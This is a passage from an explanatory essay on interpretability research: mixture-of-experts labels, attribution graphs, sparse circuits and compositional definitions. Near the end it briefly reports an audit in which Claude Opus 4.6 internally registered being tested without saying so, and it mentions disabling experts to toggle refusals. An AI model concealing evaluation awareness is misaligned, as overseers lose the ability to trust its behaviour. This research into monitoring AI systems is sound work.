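They also tested whether descriptions could predict routing. For each expert, a language model combined the evidence from 45 features into one description, and another model used that description to judge whether a passage contained tokens the router had sent to that expert. The average F1 on gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60 and 0.34.

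This is a clear improvement, but the descriptions still leave a lot of the routing unpredicted. Each test had 15 passages with tokens that went to the expert and 85 without. For one version of the gpt-oss-20b descriptions, the reported precision and recall correspond to finding about 10 of the 15 and wrongly flagging about 11 of the 85. Adding more features improves the score slowly. Going from 25 to 45 raised it by about 0.03 and made a description about 90 tokens longer.

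Routing is hard to interpret partly because many features affect each choice. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier predicted routing with an F1 of 0.19 when it could use only one active feature per token, and 0.73 when it could use all 128. There may therefore be no short explanation for each choice.

### How far the two results conflict

The neuron results are consistent with the clusters. As Lasy and colleagues point out, each neuron in an expert can have a single meaning while the expert has several unrelated functions. For example, an expert could have one neuron for bruises and another for diodes. Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert should perform a coherent task if it consists mostly of single-concept neurons and receives a coherent family of tokens. This step from neurons to experts is doubtful because the clusters suggest that the family often isn't coherent.

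Studies disagree about the labels. Lasy and colleagues ran Herbst's labelling method through their own test, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, far below the original 0.8. Much of this gap comes from differences between the tests. Half of the passages in the original test were positive, so always answering "active" would have scored 0.67. In the new test, 15 in 100 were positive, so the same strategy would score 0.26. The new test also counted a passage as positive if any of its tokens went to the expert, whereas the original drew its positive passages from those in which the expert had the largest effect.

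This last difference matters most because an average OLMoE expert receives one token in eight, but its label comes from only 20 passages. The label may correctly describe the expert's strongest effects and still leave out most of what the expert does. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, labels made this way were so narrow that they scored exactly zero on the new test.

The two accounts would fit together better if each expert performed one operation on many kinds of input. Herbst and colleagues looked for this by separately measuring how distinctive an expert's incoming tokens and promoted tokens are. In the late layers of OLMoE, the promoted tokens became much more distinctive, especially when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 small groups rather than ten broad ones. (Some of the difference between the two groupings is built in, because merging groups can never raise this measure.)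 An expert that closes brackets could well receive text on any subject, but it is hard to think of one operation that suits both C++ preprocessor directives and the names of spices, a combination that Lasy and colleagues report for another expert.

My reading of "what the expert does" therefore has to stay separate from "when the router chooses it".

Someone who wants to switch off an expert needs to know everything it does, because switching it off removes all of its functions at once. Lasy and colleagues point out that other researchers were able to toggle a model's refusals of unsafe requests by disabling a few experts. This shows that those experts take part in refusing, but not that refusing is all they do.

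The router's choices are still far from arbitrary. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of features. These dictionaries accounted for 51.8% of the variation in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% when they reshuffled the pairing of experts and dictionaries for every stretch of text. Part of the advantage may come from geometry, because each expert's outputs can vary in at most 704 of 2,816 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether people can interpret the features.

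### Paths that are easier to read than experts

Ye and colleagues agree that single experts are polysemantic, and propose interpreting the sequence of experts that a token passes through. Suppose one expert receives tokens about spices and diodes, and an expert in the next layer receives tokens about spices and bruises. Tokens that pass through both experts are about spices. The path has one meaning although neither expert does, so it is easier to interpret than the individual experts.

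For this to work, different layers have to sort tokens in different ways. Ye and colleagues checked this by splitting each hidden state into a part that can affect the router's scores and a part that can't. The split is exact because the router is linear. In gpt-oss-20b, a hidden state has 2,880 dimensions, but with 32 experts at most 32 of them can affect the scores. Across six models, the part the router uses predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, but the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. The other part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. It also held most of the information about a token's language, identity and position.

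They then followed about ten million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, recording the top expert in each layer. Tokens that took the same path often had related meanings across languages. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish *grasa* (fat). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

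These examples are striking, but the comparison with single experts isn't quite fair. There are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers, so a path picks out a far narrower set of tokens than an expert does, and narrow sets are more likely to be coherent. Ye and colleagues ran an automated check of interpretability on clusters of hidden states, not on single experts. At least 95% of the clusters passed, both for the part of the hidden state that the router uses and for the rest, including clusters that mostly repeated a single token. Clusters from the part that the router uses were more varied, with an average of 4.3 different tokens among ten, compared with 1.1 for the rest.

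Even if every path is coherent, there are too many for anyone to read. The paths also leave out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b uses for each token in each layer. A path's description covers only what its tokens have in common and omits what the nine experts did to them.

### Models built to have readable parts

If experts have several jobs because topics outnumber experts, an obvious remedy is to add experts. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built language models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they assembled each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half. An expert's mixing weight is the product of the weights of its halves. The largest model averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model of similar size.

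Labels can mislead here too, even for the experts that look very specific. An expert labelled "Chemical Compounds" responds to letters in HClO and SO₂, but also to the F in "Formula F2", which looks more like a product name. "Letters in formulas and codes" might be a better label.

Sharing halves also prevents the router from choosing each expert independently. If it picks first halves 1 and 2 and second halves 3 and 4, it activates all four combinations, even if only two are useful. Park and colleagues use several routers per layer, which loosens this constraint but doesn't remove it.

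Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to make the neurons readable instead. They start from the fact that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one wide network. Multiply the activity of each expert's neurons, zᵢ, by the expert's mixing weight, and join the results into one long list:

z = (g₁z₁, g₂z₂, …, gₙzₙ), y = Wz.

The output matrix W is the same for every input. The gate remains, because the mixing weights are now part of the neurons' activity. Most of the wide network is inactive for any one token, which should reduce the need for superposition.

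The MoE-X model is designed to have even fewer active neurons. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many neuron activations to exactly zero, and its router picks the experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. This routing rule is easy to state, but a reader still couldn't tell from a piece of text which experts the router will pick.

Yang and colleagues trained several designs on written records of chess games, where one can compare neurons with facts about the board. They measured how well the best single neurons matched such facts, and how well the neurons could reconstruct the board:

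| Design | Match with board facts | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Most of the gain over an ordinary mixture came from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction to 0.829, compared with 0.740 for the new router alone. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet did worse than the dense model because its experts' weights depend on one another. But their test scored neurons, and Park and colleagues' claim is about experts, so the test doesn't settle whether Monet's experts are readable.

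### What the labels leave out

Even if each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts had an accurate label, a reader would still have to work out which experts the router will choose to predict what the model does with a token. An expert's label isn't enough for that, because the choice also depends on the scores of the other 63 experts in its layer.

The reader would then have to combine eight outputs in every layer. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a forum post about building models from tiny experts, gives an example of how this could go wrong. One feature means "dog" when active alone and another means "cat", but together they mean "bird". Labels for the separate features would not include "bird". Training for accuracy may encourage such codes, since they let a model store more meanings in the same number of parts. The post's author proposes checking whether pairs of experts that are often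 active together carry meanings that neither has alone.

A label may also not show whether the expert or the router does the work it describes. An expert that "closes LaTeX brackets" might, like the digit experts that always gave the same answer, promote a closing bracket every time it is active, while the router detects when one is due. *Interpretable by Construction* likewise distinguishes knowing when an expert is active from knowing what it computes.

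Expert labels are least helpful for predicting the effect of a change, such as replacing one word. The new word changes the hidden state, which can change which experts the router selects in one layer. Their outputs then change the router's scores in the next layer. Between the expert layers, attention also moves information from token to token, using weights that depend on the text, and the expert labels don't describe this process.

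## Circuit graphs that hold attention fixed

Attention works like a mixture of experts in which the positions in a text take the place of the experts. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, has several attention heads in each layer. To update a token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query from that token's hidden state. It also computes a key and a value, two more lists, from that token and from each earlier one. Comparing the query with each key gives a score for each position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs

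o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

Each value vⱼ is a linear function of the hidden state at position j, so the components are simple. The attention weights αⱼ depend on the text and together act as a soft gate on the values.

Suppose an attention head reads from two earlier words, whose values are +1 and −1. If their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Replacing the word that the head is updating changes the query. If the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the output becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though the values stay the same because they come from the earlier words. Someone who explained the first output as +0.9 from one word and −0.1 from the other would be correct about that output, but would repeat the frozen-gate error by expecting it to stay at 0.8 after the replacement.

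### Building a graph for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic build attribution graphs, each of which shows how a language model arrived at its next token for one particular prompt. They deliberately hold attention fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the transformer's MLP layers, which are hard to interpret because their neurons are often polysemantic. These layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately. (In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts take their place.) The replacement is called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a list of features, while a transcoder uses features to reproduce what a layer computes. Each feature takes the hidden state at one layer as input, stays at zero unless that input passes a threshold, and then adds to the reproduced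 MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalizes errors in those outputs and having many active features.

The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. People label the features by looking at the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

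When a transcoder replaced its MLP layers, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text. Still, a model that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining it.

The second step removes the mismatch for one prompt at a time. Ameisen and colleagues record how far the transcoder's output differs from the real one at each layer and position, and add the difference back as an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization factors, which rescale the hidden states, at their values in the original model on that prompt. The patched model reproduces the original's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work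 in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

Freezing makes the effects of features on one another linear. The input to feature t, before its threshold, is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activity of node s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. Each term becomes an edge in the graph. If attention could vary, wₛₜ would itself depend on the features, and the input would no longer divide neatly into one share per node.

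Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the third step is to prune. An algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still include hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features for saying D, A and G in the right places, which feed into a "say DAG" feature. "National" hardly appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

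### Testing the graph

A graph describes the patched model, so any conclusion it suggests about the original model is a hypothesis. To test these hypotheses, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activity, and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. In the acronym example, suppressing each word's features weakened the features for its initial.

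Their addition example shows how detailed such a test can be. When Haiku completes 36 + 59, one path through the graph computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 left the estimate mostly intact but changed the last digit, and the model answered 98, which ends in the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The test confirms that the paths are separate, but it doesn't establish a rule for predicting the exact answer.

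Across many pairs of features, one feature's influence on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The agreement was reasonable one layer after a change but much worse after many layers. For the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so those successes are fairly coarse evidence.

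The error nodes are another measure of what is missing. For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61, meaning 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% began at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. With a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer one, the score was 0.37. In one case, where a request for malicious software was written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

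### When attention does the work

In one example, Ameisen and colleagues give Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continues with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output. This shows that the model said "Sally" because the name was in the prompt, but not why it attended to that word rather than, say, "visiting".

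For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model knew that option B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, and that for many other prompts this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

The interventions can't reveal this problem, because they also hold attention at its original values. If weakening a feature would normally make a head attend elsewhere, as in the example with values of +1 and −1, neither the graph nor the interventions would show this shift.

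Attribution graphs also omit features that were inactive on the prompt, though their inactivity may be what matters. Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact, one must explain why the declining features stayed off. The researchers found the declining features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". A researcher has to suspect such a mechanism already to choose that comparison.

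### Explaining the attention scores

A follow-up from Anthropic extends the graphs to attention. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score is linear in the hidden state at each of the two positions separately. If both hidden states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

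score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWuⱼ).

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activities of the features at the query and key positions, uᵢ and uⱼ are the features' directions, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. The full sum also includes bias and error terms. A second calculation divides each edge of the graph among the heads that carry it, so a reader can look up the feature pairs for the heads that matter.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, two interactions stood out in the heads that carry "Sally" forward. One responds to any name, and the other responds to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from the first name to the title before it. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the heads to do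 this, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. This suggests that other heads normally change their attention to compensate.

Another case closely resembles the small example with unchanged values. Haiku answers "Yes" to the statement that a banana is yellow and "No" to the statement that it is red. Features on the word "banana" contribute to both answers. Whether they support "Yes" or "No" depends on which attention heads carry them, not on differences between the features. One set of heads attends strongly to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Changing a "yellow" feature to a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to flip the answer to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the process they had expected, in which the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it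 with the colour in the question. Some of the same heads also checked whether 18 + 5 = 23.

Splitting an attention score into feature pairs doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because softmax makes positions compete for attention. If two positions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a third appears with the same score as the first, the weights become 0.47, 0.05 and 0.47. The first position loses almost half of its attention, although its score and the feature pairs that produce it haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs at all positions, but have no automatic way to find the competing positions that matter.

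The number of pairs is also a problem, because with 100 active features at each position, one score has 10,000 pairs. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) reduces this number for GPT-2, a much smaller model, by training separate features for queries and keys. About 10 to 20 of each are active per token, which leaves about 100 to 400 pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* instead looks for a few readable groups of directions in which queries and keys must match to give a high score.

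The extension also complicates the rest of the graph, because information can pass between features several layers apart through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Effects that pass through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and may hold only near the prompt in question. The new method found the "correct answer" features that attract attention to 1945 in the multiple-choice question, but error nodes still hid how the model had recognised it as the correct answer.

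### One graph for every prompt

Since each attribution graph covers only one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that are the same for every input. The strength of the direct connection from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the direction the first adds to the hidden state and the direction the second reads from it, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

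Most of these connections were hard to interpret, even between features with clear labels. Millions of features share a hidden state with far fewer dimensions, so almost every feature has some connection to every other. In the example of three concepts stored in two neurons at angles of 120 degrees, a detector for the second concept has a connection of −½ from the first, even if no text ever contains both. Such a connection, called interference, has no effect on what the model does with real text. According to a 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, even a perfect set of features would not solve the problem, because their connections would still have to pass through the same limited number of dimensions.

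One remedy is to multiply each connection by a measure of how often the two features are active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and left more sensible ones. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the remedy also removes a connection that matters.

Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they limited the inputs. They gave the model all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For instance, features for the digits 6 and 9 feed a "6 + 9" feature, which feeds a feature for outputting a number that ends in 5.

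When they checked each feature on every sum, they also found that they had mislabelled many of the features. Based on examples from ordinary text, they had thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but if the wrong one were right, the feature would also be active for 37 + 58. An incorrect label can therefore go unnoticed in the graph of a single prompt and cause mistakes when someone applies it to other prompts.

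Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders produced narrower features, so more accurate replacements may make it harder to reuse what one has learned from a graph.

These prompt-independent connections also leave out attention. Including it would require knowing where each head attends in any text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for studying individual heads across a model's whole range of data, but a person still has to work out what each head does.

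### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that has few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, and researchers don't need a replacement model.

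They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other node held at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

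The simplest example is a circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges that determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is constant, so it attends to the opening mark, wherever it is, and copies its type.

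Here the gate is as easy to interpret as the values. The attention weights depend on the text only through a single feature with an obvious meaning, and the rule fits in one sentence. A reader can therefore predict what the circuit will do when the text changes, which they couldn't do from a graph with frozen attention.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. Its first attention head gives every earlier token about the same weight, so it averages an "open bracket" signal across them. A later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket, two brackets in ten tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1. But two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than a flat list of ten tokens gives. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists. The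 whole network did fail on them, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

This is better evidence of understanding than a readable diagram, because the researchers used the parts and their connections to predict a mistake they hadn't seen. But it concerns very simple behaviour. They worked through only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes had one clear meaning on the task but other meanings in the rest of the training data. The quotation circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the rest of the network. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, therefore examines single weights over the entire training distribution instead of one task at a time.

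At a given size, sparser wiring makes a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that large parts of even these small models remain uninterpreted.

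The researchers hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states before each attention and MLP layer. They train the pair to reproduce the dense model's output even when part of the computation runs in the sparse one. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model is again a substitute, so it may not faithfully reflect how the dense model works.

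### The position in December 2026

Some researchers now doubt that ordinary networks need a substitute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that people can study most neurons directly, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for a well-known image model whose last layers had seemed incoherent. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons in language models as sparse and predictable. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this applies to those companies' unpublished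 designs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

If these results hold up, graphs could use the model's own neurons and avoid many of the errors a transcoder introduces. But readable neurons would not explain attention. In the banana example, the information that reached the answer was similar in both cases, but the heads attended to different positions.

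The two best-known teams in the field have moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use. On 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully by splitting it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proven difficult.

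Besides difficulty, Lindsey cites an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the growing ability of models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The decision therefore shows that a team that spent years on complete accounts no longer expects them to arrive soon enough, though they may still be possible.

Translating internal activity into text has proven easier, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe a hidden state and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the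 model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, and the researchers checked their findings by other methods. An auditor could learn from an accurate description what information is present at one position in one text, but not which words the model attended to to get it, or what it would have attended to in a different text.

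## General accounts of when interpretable parts make an interpretable whole

A person can understand how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler, and how to code and train a neural network. That knowledge covers every physical part of a computer that runs a trained network, and every connection between the parts. But the same person may have no idea how the network distinguishes a 4 from a 9. So interpretable parts don't always make an interpretable system, even when somebody understands how the parts are connected.

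One example is enough to prove that claim, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises, and no researcher tries to explain a network through its transistors. The argument has more force against plans to divide a network into thousands of small circuits and have a different person explain each one. The more pieces there are, the more of the work is in combining the explanations. Someone who watched a single logic gate while a program ran could confirm that the gate worked correctly, but would learn almost nothing about whether the program was malicious.

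A natural reply is that engineers routinely combine huge numbers of parts. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, yet its developers can navigate it. On this view, people can build an interpretable whole from interpretable parts, mostly by organising them well. Whether anyone understands such systems well enough is debatable, because a program can have a good high-level description and still contain a hidden fault. But it is useful to ask what engineers do to keep their systems manageable.

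### What an interface adds

Part of the answer is that engineers give their components interfaces. *Interfaces*, a text on open computer systems, defines an interface as a description of only those services that other components may depend on. A programmer who stores records in a database needs to know which commands add and return a record, but can ignore how the database arranges its memory. *It's All About Interfaces*, a blog post about making desktop software much smaller, asks whether a reasonable person would object to running such software on a processor with more than two billion transistors. Presumably few would, since the software depends only on the processor's instructions.

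Interfaces can also mislead. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* retells a story by the designer Don Norman, whose fridge had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "refrigerator". The labels matched what the owner wanted to adjust, the temperature of each compartment, but the fridge had only one thermostat. One control set the thermostat and the other set how the cold air was split between the compartments, so each control affected both temperatures. Suppose the fridge produces 10 units of cooling and sends 70% to the freezer, so the freezer gets 7 units and the other compartment gets 3. To give the freezer one more unit without changing the other compartment's share of 3 units, the owner has to raise the total to 11 and the freezer's percentage to about 73%.

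To find the slope of a mixture with fixed weights, a reader needs only each expert's slope and weight. With a gate, the reader has to know the experts' outputs too. In the two-line mixture, for example, changing the expert x + 10 to x + 4 leaves that expert's slope at 1 but makes the mixture flat at x = 5.

Engineers' systems also have good interfaces because their builders wanted them. *Search versus design* describes design as a loop in which people build something that works, rearrange it into pieces that each have a simple and accurate story, and then build on those stories. Training a network is instead a search that tries changes and keeps those that lower the error, and nobody needs a story about any piece. Most networks that do a task well probably can't be divided into pieces with simple, accurate stories, so a search that doesn't select for this property is unlikely to produce one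 that can.

This is a good reason to doubt that the engineers' success carries over to trained models, but it applies only when training does nothing to encourage readability. Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to zero and found a circuit for quotation marks whose attention rule can be stated in one sentence. Their models were much less efficient to train, so readable structure may be possible but require much more compute.

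### Explaining every part and every combination

Merry and colleagues propose a test for whether a model is inherently explainable, which requires explaining how its parts combine as well as what each part does. They draw the model as a graph of operations and divide it into pieces. Someone must state what each piece does and give evidence, such as a derivation or an experiment, then do the same wherever pieces combine, up to the whole model. The model passes if these explanations cover every operation and every combination, and the intended audience can follow them. They present the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable in some other way.

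One sentence can explain how the parts of a small decision tree combine: each input follows exactly one path, and the leaf at the end of that path gives the output. In the earlier example with separate parts for age and blood pressure, the explanation must state whether the model adds or multiplies their outputs.

They apply the test to a real model that uses both features. PREDICT estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease within five years, and about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it. Its designers fitted it to the records of 401,752 patients. It has separate versions for women and men, each with 12 predictors. The model computes a score η, which is a weighted sum of the predictors plus three products of pairs of predictors, and converts the score into a risk:

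risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η).

S₀, the chance that a person with average or reference values for every predictor goes five years without an event, is 0.9832 for women. The explanation has 12 pieces for single predictors, four for groups such as demographics and medication, and one for the whole model.

In PREDICT, the contributions of age and blood pressure add up in η, but because of the exponential, adding to η multiplies the hazard, the rate at which events occur. One of the three products is also age times blood pressure, so the effect of blood pressure can't be stated correctly without specifying age. For a woman who takes no blood-pressure medication, ten extra points of systolic pressure raise the hazard by about 23% at age 40 but only 8% at age 70.

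The conversion from score to risk also affects how the parts combine. For an otherwise average woman, the five-year risk rises from 1.7% to 2.9% with diabetes alone and to 4.1% with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) alone. With both conditions, the model predicts a risk of 6.9%, higher than the 5.3% obtained by adding the two separate increases to 1.7%.

The published explanation contains the kind of mistake that the test is meant to prevent. The product of medication and blood pressure appears in the formulas for both blood pressure and medication. Each formula makes sense separately, but the overall explanation adds them together and so counts the product twice. For a woman on medication whose blood pressure is 30 points above average, this makes the hazard about 12% too low. One of the individual pieces also has an error. It lists former smokers' risk as 15–25% higher, but the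 evidence for it shows 8–9%.

Both mistakes are in the explanation, not in PREDICT. They are easy to find because Merry and colleagues put each claim next to its evidence, which is a point in favour of their method. But the mistakes remained after Merry and colleagues had checked the explanation by hand and declared its coverage complete, so complete coverage doesn't ensure a correct explanation.

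Merry and colleagues' argument about dense neural networks is less convincing. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections. These have 2³³⁶ possible subsets, a number with 102 digits, so they conclude that searching for meaningful pieces is intractable. But a linear regression with 336 features has just as many connections and subsets, and nobody needs to search through them. The difficulty depends on whether anything indicates where to divide the model. As they point out, the missing connections in a sparse network can indicate this.

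### Labels that must match behaviour

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, use category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine, to draw a model as boxes joined by wires. The drawing shows only the structure, and a separate mapping assigns a function to each box and a set of possible values to each wire.

One of their examples predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season affects the sprinkler and the rain, which together determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. An interpretation labels one wire "sprinkler" and labels its values 0 and 1 "off" and "on". Labels for the structure must agree with those for the functions and values wherever both exist.

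Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable if every part has a meaning that people understand. They treat size as a separate matter, so even a huge set of rules qualifies, though a reader may need software to trace its decisions. They consider their definition closest to decomposability, one of Lipton's meanings of interpretability.

Much of the apparent contradiction between this claim and the transistor argument is about the word "interpretable". If "switch" counts as a meaningful label for a transistor, a computer running a trained network might satisfy the definition. Tull and colleagues let the user decide which labels are meaningful, and they stress that drawing a neural network as a diagram doesn't make it interpretable. Their definition explains what it means for all the parts to be interpretable, but it doesn't show that a person who understands the parts can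 predict what the whole will do.

The drawings are still useful, because some facts about the whole follow from the wiring alone. If no path leads from an input to the output, that input can't affect the output. In a drawing of the lender's model, a path runs from age through the gate to the prediction, so a reader would not conclude that age is irrelevant just because no expert uses it. But a path doesn't show what effect an input has, or even that it has one. A gate that takes every feature as input also creates a path from each one.

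To draw stronger conclusions, one must know how the boxes in a diagram behave together. Suppose a language model is built so that "Alice is with Bob" gives Alice the same location as Bob, and a text says that Bob is in the garden. One can then simplify the diagram step by step to prove that the model will answer "the garden" when asked where Alice is. Tull and colleagues call this a rewrite explanation. Typical neural networks don't allow it, because their internal parts lack the necessary meanings.

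*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for trained networks. It requires the label a part gets from its place in the structure to match the label it would get from its behaviour. An expert labelled "injuries" that also handles diodes and resistors fails this condition. The descriptions must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does. Otherwise, "a mathematical function" would be a correct description of every part.

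If the reconstruction of each part is exact, joining the parts reproduces the whole. Gauderis and colleagues allow small errors, however, and a gate can magnify them. The hard-gated version of the two-line mixture switches from x + 10 to x at x = 5. An explanation that puts the switch at 5.01 misplaces it by only 0.01, but its output is wrong by 10 for every input between 5 and 5.01. By contrast, in a fixed average, an error of 0.01 in each expert can't change the output by more than 0.01. An explanation of a gated model therefore has to be checked as a whole, even if each part has passed its own check.

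### Measuring the length of an explanation

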